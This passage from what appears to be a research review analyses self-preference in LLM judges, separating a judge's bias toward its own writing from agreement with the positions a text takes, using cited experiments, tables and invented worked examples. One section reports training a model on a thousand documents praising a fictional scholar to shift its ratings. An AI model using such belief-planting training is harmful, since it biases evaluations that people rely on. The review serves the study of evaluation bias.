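The proxy control pairs a wrong answer from the judge with a wrong answer from the proxy, but the two answers can take different positions. Suppose the right option on a multiple-choice question is C and the judge chose B. If the proxy chose D, the judge may prefer its own answer only because it treats B as correct. The control does not remove this stance agreement, which stays in the remainder and looks like a preference for the judge's own work.

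But if the proxy also chose B, the judge may favor the proxy's answer for the same reason it favors its own. The control then subtracts that preference, which is counted in the 89.6% that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to uncertainty. A judge that confidently passes a wrong answer because it shares the mistake is not uncertain, however. Some of what the control removes may therefore be stance agreement rather than noise, and we can't tell how much from the headline figure.

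An appendix to the study comes close to separating the two. The researchers kept only proxies that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that the two texts differed in author, wording and reasoning but reached the same conclusion. These are the average remainders over MATH500, MBPP+ and MMLU, on a scale where 0.10 is 10 percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Judge | Same wrong answer | All proxies |
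|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.135 (0.023) | +0.044 (0.018) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.118 (0.024) | +0.116 (0.017) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.079 (0.025) | +0.128 (0.017) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.001 (0.025) | +0.001 (0.019) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.019 (0.021) | −0.056 (0.015) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.031 (0.019) | +0.008 (0.015) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.035 (0.023) | −0.027 (0.014) |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.041 (0.027) | −0.068 (0.018) |
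| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.048 (0.021) | −0.052 (0.014) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.054 (0.028) | +0.005 (0.019) |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.091 (0.024) | −0.096 (0.016) |

(The right-hand column doesn't match the averages from the main results, where Llama 3.3 70B would have about 0.095, so the figures are only comparable within this table.)

Eight of the 11 judges showed no preference for their own version of a mistake over someone else's version of the same mistake, and Gemma 2 9B clearly preferred the other version. For these judges, there is no self-preference left for authorship or familiar wording to explain. But most of them also had little or no remaining self-preference against ordinary proxies, so the test gives little evidence about whether stance agreement had influenced their judgments.

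The other three judges are more informative because they showed a preference in the first place. Agreement with the final answer cannot fully explain that preference, since the figures in the middle column would then be near zero. Qwen 2.5 32B's remainder hardly moved, and Llama 3.3 70B's went up. Only Qwen 2.5 72B's fell, by about 0.05, as one would expect if agreement had been part of the cause, but given the standard errors, that drop could be chance.

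Differences in ability, as well as authorship, could explain the remainder. The three judges are among the strongest in the panel, and many of their proxies came from weaker models. A stronger model may argue more persuasively for a wrong answer, and a judge could prefer its version for that reason. In another check, Roytburg and colleagues used only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy, whatever wrong answer they gave. The remainder was then 0.079 for Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.039 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.021 for Llama 3.3 70B, and only the first was more than two standard errors from zero. They did not combine the two restrictions, so no comparison holds both the answer and the writer's ability fixed.

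The match is also inexact in places. A judge may agree with its own reasoning steps as well as its conclusion, and those steps still differ between the two texts. For code, it is unclear what counts as a shared wrong answer, since two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. Results for MMLU alone would be easier to interpret, because there the same wrong answer means the same letter.

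### Reasoning before the verdict, tested again

Roytburg and colleagues also applied the proxy control to judges that reason first, and described the benefit as inconsistent. On MMLU, they saw self-preference rise. The raw figures did rise for four of the five judges, but the remainders fell for all five:

| Judge on MMLU | Own wrong answer, no reasoning | Own wrong answer, with reasoning | Remainder, no reasoning | Remainder, with reasoning |
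|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 46.0% | 0.3 | −12.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 68.2% | 23.3 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.8% | 48.1% | 10.3 | −4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60.0% | 69.6% | 12.9 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 67.6% | 69.3% | 17.1 | 10.3 |

By the researchers' own standard, then, reasoning reduced self-preference on MMLU. It made judges more likely to pick a wrong answer, but it mattered less whether that answer was their own. A judge that works through a question again and makes the same mistake would behave this way. The two runs covered very different numbers of cases (58 and 591 for Llama 3.3 70B), so small differences between them mean little.

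Results on the other tests conflict. On MBPP+, the remainder fell for four of the five judges. On MATH500, it rose for three, and for Qwen 2.5 14B it went from −2.8 to 18.4, although the −2.8 is based on only 28 cases. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning makes judges choose their own errors less often. That may still hold for the judges' verdicts, but it doesn't follow that reasoning removes whatever makes a judge treat its own errors differently from other models' errors.

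### How small a preference each study could detect

Other researchers have controlled for quality statistically. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts, 5,364 answers in all. Three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and conciseness, and the same nine models rated them too. The researchers then fitted

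judge's score = α + δ + β·(human score) + γ·[own answer] + λ·[same family] + η + error

Here α is a constant, δ allows for a judge being strict or lenient, β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and η adjusts for the quality being rated. The square brackets equal 1 when the description inside them is true and 0 otherwise. γ is the extra credit a judge gives its own answer over another answer with the same human score.

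GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive γ, two older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own outputs. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. The effects were small, about 0.02 on a scale where most scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but that was enough to change which of the top two models ranked higher. The study could detect much smaller effects than most, but its threshold for significance was lenient. With 90% intervals and nine judges, about one judge would appear biased by chance.

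The quality control depends on the human scores, and the raters' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If noisy ratings capture only part of the true difference between a strong model's answers and a weak one's, the regression will count some of the rest as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they got similar results when they replaced the human scores with those of other AI judges. They did not control for the judge's own view. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-preference was larger on logical correctness, which includes factual accuracy, than on most other qualities. A judge that marks answers as correct when they match its own view would produce that pattern.

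Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no self-preference in a different task, deciding whether to accept corrections. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, such as one to use only capital letters. A program confirmed the error and checked that a proposed edit fixed it without breaking anything else. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation in which it had written the draft, and a model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation. Over 85 drafts, the writers rejected 15.3% of the valid edits and the outside models rejected 20.4%. The writers' rejection rate was therefore 5.1 points lower, with a 95% interval for the difference from −12.9 to 2.7 points. A positive difference would have meant that writers defended their own drafts.

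Taken at face value, that interval rules out a defensive bias of more than 2.7 points. But the outsiders were different models with different standards. Writers in all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of edits, while outsiders rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%, so strict outsiders could have hidden a real bias. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, and most of the remainders in Roytburg and colleagues' results are smaller than that. Guey and Bougault's four models were also mid-tier, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the edits involved capital letters and keywords rather than any position a model might hold.

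Żatuchin's null result on product, paper and film descriptions is more precise, because his analysis would probably have detected a 3.4-point preference. His calculations suggest that with five models, even 3,000 trials per pairing of writer and judge would give only an 85% chance of detecting a five-point preference. Eight models would do as well with 200 trials per pairing, because much of the noise comes from quirks of particular pairings, which more trials don't reduce.

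Two further studies suggest that self-preference is not a general trait of judges. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare answers whose scores from two other models, out of ten, were within a quarter of a point of each other. Relative to a baseline that excluded the judge's own answers, eight judges favored their own answers, nine disfavored them and three were close to neutral. Chae and colleagues found that self-preference disappeared when blinded judges rated story ingredients that models had selected but not written.

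Ansari and colleagues' medical study, in which all eight judges favored their own answers, is harder to reconcile with the artifact view. A judge that ranks eight answers at random puts its own in the middle on average, so guessing could explain the result for Qwen 3.8 27B, which wrote the weakest answers. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers, so guessing would have lowered their rank, but the model ranked them higher than the outside judges did. The judges may still have favored their own answers because they agreed with the medical opinions in them.

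## What judges do when authorship and position conflict

Separating the effects of authorship and position requires answers where the two conflict. The judge must grade text it wrote against its own view and text another model wrote in support of that view.

### Estimating the two effects

Suppose a judge scores the four memos on the traffic charge out of ten, and an experimenter averages the scores over many such questions. The scores in this table are invented:

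| | Position the judge agrees with | Position the judge opposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by the judge** | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| **Written by another model** | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The authorship effect is how much higher, on average, the judge scores its own memo than the other model's memo on the same side. The difference is 0.4 when the judge agrees with that side and 0.2 when it doesn't, so the effect is 0.3. The stance effect is how much higher, on average, the judge scores a memo it agrees with than one by the same writer that it disagrees with. The difference is 1.3 for the judge's own memos and 1.1 for the other model's, so the effect is 1.2. The interaction is the gap between the two authorship differences, 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which means this judge favors its own writing a little more when it also agrees with it.

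Ordinary grading mostly compares a memo the judge wrote and agrees with (the first cell) with another model's memo that the judge disagrees with (the last cell). The gap is 7.4 − 5.9 = 1.5 points. A researcher who calls this gap self-preference attributes all 1.5 points to authorship, but authorship accounts for 0.3 and agreement for 1.2. The gap always equals the sum of the two effects, even when they interact.

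The remaining two memos put authorship and position in conflict. The judge scores the other model's memo higher by 7.0 − 6.1 = 0.9 points, which is the stance effect minus the authorship effect. This comparison alone shows only which effect is larger. The ordinary comparison gives their sum, 1.5 points, so the stance effect is (1.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.2 points and the authorship effect is (1.5 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.3 points.

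### The memo a judge would not normally write

The arithmetic assumes that the four memos are equally good. The judge's own memo against the charge is the most likely exception, because the judge has to write it on instruction. Suppose half-hearted writing lowered that memo's score by 0.4 points, so that an equally good version would have scored 6.5. The authorship effect would then be 0.5, the stance effect 1.0 and the interaction −0.2. All three estimates would change, and the interaction would change sign.

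It is unclear whether models write worse when they argue against their own view. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, after checking that each model gave a stable answer to every one. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended the position they held. But when GPT-5 compared the arguments each debater had written for and against that debater's own view, it tended to rate the arguments against as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence.

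The first result may reflect the judge's own views more than the writing. Carro and colleagues measured the debaters' beliefs but not Haiku's. If the models mostly hold the same views, a debater that defends its own view is usually defending Haiku's as well. Haiku's verdicts fit that explanation. Depending on the format, it chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeats, across different debaters. Random verdicts would score roughly 58% to 64%, if the measure is the share of the more common verdict. Some positions are also easier to defend, and the questions included dilemmas with a fairly obvious answer.

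Radharapu and colleagues found that their judges gave similar scores to opposing arguments, and they take this as a sign that a model can argue either side about equally well. But those scores came from a copy of the model that wrote the arguments, so they are not independent evidence.

An experimenter could avoid much of the quality problem by having two models that disagree about the charge score the same four memos. A memo's quality affects both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Suppose the two judges are equally strict and show the effects above, with no interaction. The judge that supports the charge scores its own memo for the charge 1.5 points higher than the other judge does, because it adds 0.3 for authorship and 1.2 for agreement while the other adds nothing. It scores its own memo against the charge 0.9 points lower, because it adds 0.3 for authorship while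 the other adds 1.2 for agreement. The average of 1.5 and −0.9 is 0.3, the authorship effect, and half the difference between them is 1.2, the stance effect. The quality of the memos doesn't change this result, as long as the two judges value the same qualities.

### Reading questions with one right answer

Mahbub and Feng's reading comprehension experiment, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2026), comes closest to testing cases where authorship and position conflict. They tried to reduce self-preference by hiding the signs of who wrote an answer, and found that part of the preference seemed to come from something other than those signs.

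Mahbub and Feng used the 2,086 validation questions of QuALITY, a collection of stories and magazine articles of about 4,200 words each, with multiple-choice questions. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) answered each question by choosing one of four options and writing a short justification. The same models then judged pairs of answers, given the text and the question. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right, ran each pair in both orders and dropped any verdict that changed with the order.

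The stronger models overrated themselves, and the weaker models underrated themselves. DeepSeek-V3 judged that it beat the other models 73% of the time, but according to the answer key it did so 66% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 was a better judge than Llama 4 Scout overall, but a worse one in the harmful cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right.

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Over 6,669 harmful cases, the correlation between claiming the wrong answer as its own and preferring it was 0.63. Mahbub and Feng take this as support for the self-recognition view. But the two answers in a pair always chose different options, so a judge could identify its own answer by working out which option it would have picked, without recognizing any wording. It would then prefer and claim that answer for the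 same reason. A correlation of 0.63 is about what one might expect if both questions partly measured agreement with the answer.

### Replacing two words

To disguise the judge's answer, Mahbub and Feng had a model outside the panel, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in it with synonyms. The competitor's answer stayed the same. Judges then recognized their own answers less often, and in the harmful cases they picked the right answer more often. The researchers repeated the test with four more judges:

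| Judge | Picked the right answer in harmful cases | After synonyms | Recognized its own answer, all cases | After synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Every judge changed in the same direction, but only slightly. Three of the four still picked their own wrong answer about two times in three. Mistral Small's results are hard to reconcile with the self-recognition view. It almost never identified its own answers, yet it chose its own wrong answer 73% of the time. It also improved the most with the synonyms, even though its recognition barely changed.

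A clumsy synonym might make an answer worse, so Mahbub and Feng checked for this in two ways. They gave the same altered answers to judges that had not written them, and preferences shifted much less than when judges evaluated their own altered answers. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their altered versions. Five people saw each pair, in random order and without knowing which version was the original, and the 2,500 judgments showed no detectable difference in quality. With that many judgments, a preference of more than a few percentage points would probably have shown up.

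These checks make damaged quality an unlikely explanation, but they don't show whether the judge recognizes its own answers or just favors text that is familiar to it. The researchers borrowed the idea of small changes from software that detects model-written text, which works because swapping a few words usually makes a passage much less predictable to the model that wrote it and only slightly less predictable to others. A judge that favors predictable text would also react more strongly to changes in its own answers. The researchers did not measure perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to a model).

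Reducing a judge's preference for its own answers improves its accuracy when those answers are wrong but lowers it when they are right. When Mahbub and Feng counted both kinds of case, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, with gains ranging from 0.05% for GLM-4.5 Air to 5.35% for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell by 0.26% for Mistral Small, 1.06% for Llama 4 Maverick and 2.80% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 had the most severe harmful self-preference of the original five judges, but its answer was also the right one in about two thirds of its pairs, so there were more correct choices to reverse. Mahbub and Feng conclude that synonyms preserve legitimate self-preference, but this is doubtful for DeepSeek-V3.

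The researchers ran a similar test on code. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B judged their own faulty solutions to MBPP+ problems against working solutions by six other models. Qwen3-Coder 480B first rewrote the judges' programs in a different style, keeping the comments, and the researchers discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output changed. This preserves content better than rewording an essay does, since the program still computes the same thing. The judges' accuracy rose in eight of the 12 combinations of judge and opponent and stayed the same in the other four.

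Recognition changed less consistently, falling in seven combinations, staying the same in three and rising in two. When Llama 3.3 70B judged itself against GPT-3.5, its accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.6%, the largest gain, while its recognition went from 13.6% to 14.3%. Something other than recognition must have caused that gain, and perhaps the rewrite made the bug easier to see. The samples also seem tiny. Against the smallest Llama, accuracy rose from 66.67% to 83.33%, which looks like a change from four to five cases out of six.

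### Paraphrasing the competitor

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Judges then identified their original answer more often than before, and they chose it more often when it was wrong. The researchers tried this because, if two synonyms reduce self-preference by disguising the author, removing all difference in style should have reduced it further.

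The researchers conclude that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with. They call this shared belief, which is the same as stance agreement. The rise in recognition supports this conclusion. Both texts were now the judge's own writing, so style offered little help in identifying which one was "its" answer, and judges seem to have used the option they had chosen instead.

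Agreement explains why the preference survived, but it less easily explains why the preference grew. In the invented example, putting the opposing memo in the judge's words raises its score from 5.9 to 6.1. The gap shrinks from 1.5 to 1.3 because it now reflects only agreement. For the gap to have grown, either the paraphrase must have lowered the competitor's score, or the judge must have given more weight to position once the wording was alike.

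A paraphrase could easily lower the score by weakening the argument. The judge was restating a case for an option it had rejected, and it may have dropped the detail that made the case convincing, even though it was told to keep the meaning. The human quality check covered synonyms, so it does not rule this out. The study that introduced the DBG score found the opposite result: self-preference fell when a third model rewrote both answers in one style. That study used different tasks and judges, but any damage from the rewriting would have affected both sides. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by having outside judges compare the competitor's original answers with the paraphrases.

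### Swapping the reasoning

Mahbub and Feng then test the two influences against each other. Suppose the judge wrongly chose option B and the competitor correctly chose C. In the crossed test, the competitor writes a justification for B and the judge writes one for C. The judge then chooses between its own option in the competitor's words and the competitor's option in the judge's own words. These are the two cells of the memo table that don't occur in ordinary grading.

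The weaker judges became more likely to stay with their wrong option when the competitor argued for it. The three stronger judges (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) became more likely to switch to the competitor's option when they had written the argument for it themselves. Mahbub and Feng infer that shared belief has the stronger effect on weaker judges, while stronger judges favor their own writing even when it argues against their original choice.

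However, differences in reasoning quality could produce both halves of this split. A weak judge's competitors are mostly better writers, so the swap gives the wrong option a better argument and the right option a worse one. For a strong judge, the swap does the reverse. The competitor's option is also always correct in the harmful cases, so a strong judge that has read a competent argument for it, with the article at hand, has good reason to switch to it whoever wrote the argument.

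To control for quality, the researchers later looked only at cases where the competitor was also one of the three strong models, assuming that these models write reasoning of similar quality. The judges still switched, but less than before, so differences in reasoning quality probably account for some of the original effect. The remaining effect could still be a response to correctness, since the judges were switching to the right option.

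They also ran the swap on questions where the judge had been right from the start. A weaker model now argued for the judge's correct option, and the judge argued for the competitor's wrong one. Taking a strong judge and a weaker competitor, the possible explanations predict different results:

| What decides the verdict | Judge was originally wrong | Judge was originally right |
|---|---|---|
| Which text the judge wrote | Switches to the right answer | Switches to the wrong answer |
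| Which option the judge chose | Keeps the wrong answer | Keeps the right answer |
| Which reasoning is better | Switches to the right answer | Switches to the wrong answer |
| Which answer is correct | Switches to the right answer | Keeps the right answer |

Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 kept their correct option more than half the time, even though the argument for it was weaker. Together with their switches in the harmful cases, this fits the last row best. The evidence is not decisive, because a judge could give some weight to all four factors. There are also many remaining cases in which these judges may have chosen a wrong answer because they had written the argument for it. Llama 4 Scout apparently did this at least half the time. Still, the crossed test gives much weaker evidence that judges prefer their own writing than the harmful cases alone do.

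A better version would use questions on which the judge and the competitor chose different wrong options, so that the judge could not prefer either answer for being correct. Mahbub and Feng had such pairs but excluded them because they wanted to measure accuracy. Roytburg and colleagues' same-answer control avoids the problem by holding the wrong answer fixed, which leaves no difference in position to test.

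### Opinion and policy questions

No published experiment appears to have varied both real authorship and position independently on questions of opinion or policy. Three studies each include part of that design.

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, varied position while keeping the wording almost constant. They asked 15 models to rate from 1 to 7 how persuasive a claim and its opposite were, where the two often differed by a single added word. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and the same sentence with "cannot" a 6. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither sentence contains an argument. Across the models they list, the average gap between the two ratings ranged from about 0.8 to 2.6 points on harmful claims and reached 3.4 on misinformation. Telling the judges to rate the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed with the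 claim did not remove the gap.

The effect also appeared when the models graded whole essays, which are closer to policy memos. The size of a stance effect depends heavily on the judge. Gemma 2 9B scored a well-written essay with a harmful conclusion 3.4 points lower than an essay with the same structure and the opposite conclusion. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was only 0.24 points.

Most people would want a model to hesitate to praise an argument for bleach, so Zahraei and colleagues also tested a belief that is neither true nor false. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on 1,002 documents praising Soriel Anvik, a fictional scholar. The model then rated some one-line compliments about him 6 instead of 1. A version trained on 836 critical documents did the same for insults. These are the most extreme examples; the average shifts were about 1.0 to 1.7 points. The experiment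 rules out truth as the explanation but not familiarity, because training on a thousand documents praising Anvik also makes praise of him more predictable to the model.

Chae and colleagues ran a full four-cell experiment, but they crossed the real author with the author named on the label. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored the sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. The label said either that the set was the judge's own or that it came from another language model. These are the average scores:

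| | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected by the judge** | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| **Selected by another model** | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label effect was 0.43, the effect of the real author was 0.02 and the interaction was −0.01. The design made a real-author effect near zero almost certain, because the researchers had paired selections that the same judge scored almost equally when blind. Those scores already reflected any preference the judge had for its own selections. The 0.02 therefore doesn't prove that real authorship is irrelevant, and the researchers use it only to confirm that the matching worked.

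The same design gave a smaller label effect on research proposals, all of which Claude Haiku 4.5 had first rewritten in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1. Like policy memos, proposals make recommendations, but the researchers did not record whether the judges agreed with the recommendations.

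*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) has the nearest design on policy topics. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, health care and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 100%, once with no source given and once with each of nine named sources. The study collected 192,000 ratings and varied the real author, the claimed author and the evaluator independently.

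The study did not vary position independently of authorship, because each writer chose its own side. When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every pairing of writer and evaluator, so the evaluators had few opposing statements to read. The ratings also measure agreement rather than quality, so they don't show whether an evaluator would give a good memo a bad grade for taking the other side.

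The models did disagree on Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement was 91.7% with its own statements and 56.3% with Grok 2's. An ordinary self-preference test would count that difference as favoritism, even though Grok 2's statements supported independence and DeepSeek's position was different. Germani and Spitale also examined two similar pro-independence statements by Grok 2. DeepSeek's agreement was 50% with no source given and 0% when the prompt named DeepSeek as the author. Its explanation cited a conflict with the One-China policy.

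DeepSeek seems to have applied a stricter standard to a view it judged it should not have expressed, whereas a judge that favored its own statements would have raised the score. This is a single example, and the effect of such labels varied. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral agreed 98.3% with statements labeled as its own and about 94.5% with those labeled as the other models'. Still, DeepSeek's result suggests that the effects of authorship and position may not simply add together. Testing that properly would take more topics like Taiwan, where models hold different views and each can write a competent case for the other side.

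## Whether the two preferences share a mechanism

A judge's preference for its own text and its preference for positions it agrees with could have the same cause. For example, a judge that supports a traffic charge might mistake a memo for its own work because the memo also supports the charge, and score it higher for that reason. Or the two preferences might have separate causes, and their effects might add together.

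The two hypotheses predict different results when a researcher changes what the judge thinks about authorship. Suppose a judge that sees no names scores memos it agrees with 1.2 points higher than equally good memos it opposes. The researcher then tells it that another model wrote all of them. If agreement works entirely through a sense of authorship, the gap should disappear, because no memo counts as the judge's own any more. If agreement works separately, the gap should stay at 1.2 points. In a mixed case,

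gap = d + a(p₁ − p₀)

Here d is the credit the judge gives directly for agreement, and a is the credit it gives to text it identifies as its own. It identifies a memo as its own with probability p₁ when it agrees with the memo and p₀ when it doesn't. If a is 1 point, p₁ is 0.7 and p₀ is 0.3, then perceived authorship accounts for 0.4 points of the gap, and the label should cut the gap to 0.8.

This test can miss one kind of shared mechanism. Both preferences might depend on how closely a text's wording and conclusion resemble what the judge would have written, and not on any representation of who wrote it. A label wouldn't change that resemblance, so the gap would remain even though the two preferences had the same cause. Detecting such a mechanism probably requires looking inside the model.

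### Why recognition scores cannot decide

Recognition and preference scores often rise together, but results from Davidson and colleagues and from Mahbub and Feng suggest that a judge may identify "its" text by picking the one it considers best or agrees with.

A judge that does not recognize its own answers can still produce a correlation close to the 0.63 that Mahbub and Feng measured. Suppose it agrees with its own answer in half of the pairs and with the rival answer in the other half. Suppose also that, on each of the two questions, it picks the answer it agrees with 90% of the time, and that its errors are independent. Its two verdicts will then match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, which is a correlation of 0.64. If it agrees with its own answer in 70% of pairs, the correlation is still 0.60.

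Training a judge to claim certain texts as its own can also raise its preference for them, which is better evidence that authorship claims and verdicts are connected. But those experiments did not vary the stance the texts took, so they can't show whether stance agreement affects verdicts through the same connection.

### A task without the judge's own wording

Chae and colleagues ran an experiment in which graders could not use wording to tell which model had produced a set of story ingredients. They gave ten models the same list of 200 ingredients, each a sentence describing an event, character, setting or style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for writing one story, and did this 30 times. The models then graded all 300 sets on a seven-point scale for originality, coherence, how much the ingredients depended on one another, and how likely they were to lead to a story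 worth telling.

The sets still differed enough between models that a simple classifier, which compared each set with the five most similar ones, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. A judge with consistent preferences could therefore have favored its own sets even without stylistic cues.

To measure blind self-preference, the researchers fitted

score = β₀ + β·[own set] + judge + selector + set + error

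The middle terms adjust for how strict the judge is, how good the selecting model's sets are in general, and how good the particular set is. The coefficient β is the number of extra points a judge gives its own sets. It was 0.18 across all ten judges and 0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) after the researchers excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Those two judges gave at least 81% of their ratings to two adjacent scores on every criterion. There was good reason to exclude them, because a judge that gives everything similar scores will seem to favor its own sets if other judges score those sets low.

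Although the average was near zero, the spread between judges suggests that some may have favored their own sets while others marked them down. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average was still 0.18, but the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The standard deviation between judges was 0.41.

The 0.43-point effect of the labels was clearer, but it varied by judge. Compared with their blind scores, six judges gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own and lower scores to sets labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for sets labeled as their own, by 0.28 and 0.44 points respectively, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for sets labeled as another model's, by 0.34. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both. The labels named no model, so a famous name can't explain the shift.

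A belief about authorship can therefore change a score while the content stays the same. What this implies about stance agreement depends on whether a taste in story ingredients counts as a stance. It arguably does, because no set of ingredients is the correct one, and a judge that sees the model's chosen set again is grading a choice it might repeat. If so, the lack of a preference in blind grading suggests that agreement alone had little effect here.

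But the models were not very consistent in these tastes. Chae and colleagues measured the overlap between two 20-ingredient sets from the same model as the number of shared ingredients divided by the number of distinct ingredients in the two sets combined. GPT-5.5's average was 0.405, so two of its sets shared about 11 or 12 ingredients. Two sets from Mistral Large 3 shared about three, and those from the other eight models shared between four and eight. Two random sets would share two. A model that would mostly pick different ingredients next time hardly has a position on them. Two different sets also don't contradict each other the way memos for and against a charge do. Taste in this task is therefore at best a weak stance, and the result is little evidence of how judges treat policy positions they state consistently.

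The researchers in this experiment had matched the sets on each judge's blind scores, so there was almost no preference based on taste for the label to change. The missing interaction is therefore not proof of two mechanisms either.

In the follow-up with research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its novelty score by 0.24 points and its excitement score by 0.21, but lowered its feasibility score and did not significantly change its score for expected effectiveness. If the label worked by making the judge adopt the proposal's view, the feasibility and effectiveness scores should have risen, because they reflect whether the judge thinks the plan would work. The effects are small, but they suggest that the label did something other than create agreement.

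### Showing and hiding names

In real evaluations, authorship labels are usually model names. In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, showing judges these names slightly weakened self-preference, from 1.24 positions to 1.15 on the same 200 questions (95% interval for the drop: 0.04 to 0.15). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop, from 0.78 to 0.54, but only Claude Opus 5's smaller drop remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing eight judges.

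The blinded judges may still have recognized their own answers from the text, in which case a correct name would have added no information. Ansari and colleagues used only correct names, but swapped names would be more informative. If the preference followed the name, it would depend on believed authorship, and if it stayed with the answer, it would depend on style or content.

They also compared 30 medical specialties, where self-preference ranged from 0.91 positions in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine. The variation was no more than chance would produce (p = 0.19). Stance agreement might matter more in specialties where doctors disagree more, but the researchers did not measure how often the answers in each specialty gave conflicting advice.

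Names had the opposite effect in a study of payment risk. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had five models explain which kinds of merchant carry low or high risk for a payment network. Each model scored all five explanations out of ten, ten times over, first with the models' names and then with labels such as "Expert 4". The researchers subtracted the other four judges' average from the score each judge gave itself:

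| Judge | Own score minus others' average, names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.56 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.60 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.31 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.30 |

Hiding the names moved every figure 9% to 48% closer to zero. The two judges with negative figures were harsher on their own work when the names were visible, so the names did not simply add a bonus for the judge's own work.

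Some of these figures probably reflect general strictness rather than self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored GPT-5.1's explanation 0.33 points below the other judges' average, about as far below as it scored its own. The two judges that seemed self-critical were also closer to 26 payment experts than the generous judges were. GPT-5.1's score for itself was 0.01 points below the experts' average, while Gemini's was 1.14 above. Each model supplied only one set of explanations, so the ten repeats show how consistently a judge scored those texts, but not whether it would treat others the same way. Wang and colleagues take the stable signs of the differences as evidence of built-in scoring habits. Those habits could include agreement about which merchants are risky, but the study did not separate such agreement from other habits.

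A label can also work against the judge's own kind. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Thirteen AI models and 556 people chose the version that better fitted the style. These are the shares that chose GPT-4's version:

| | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
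|---|---|---|---|
| **AI judges** | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| **People** | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

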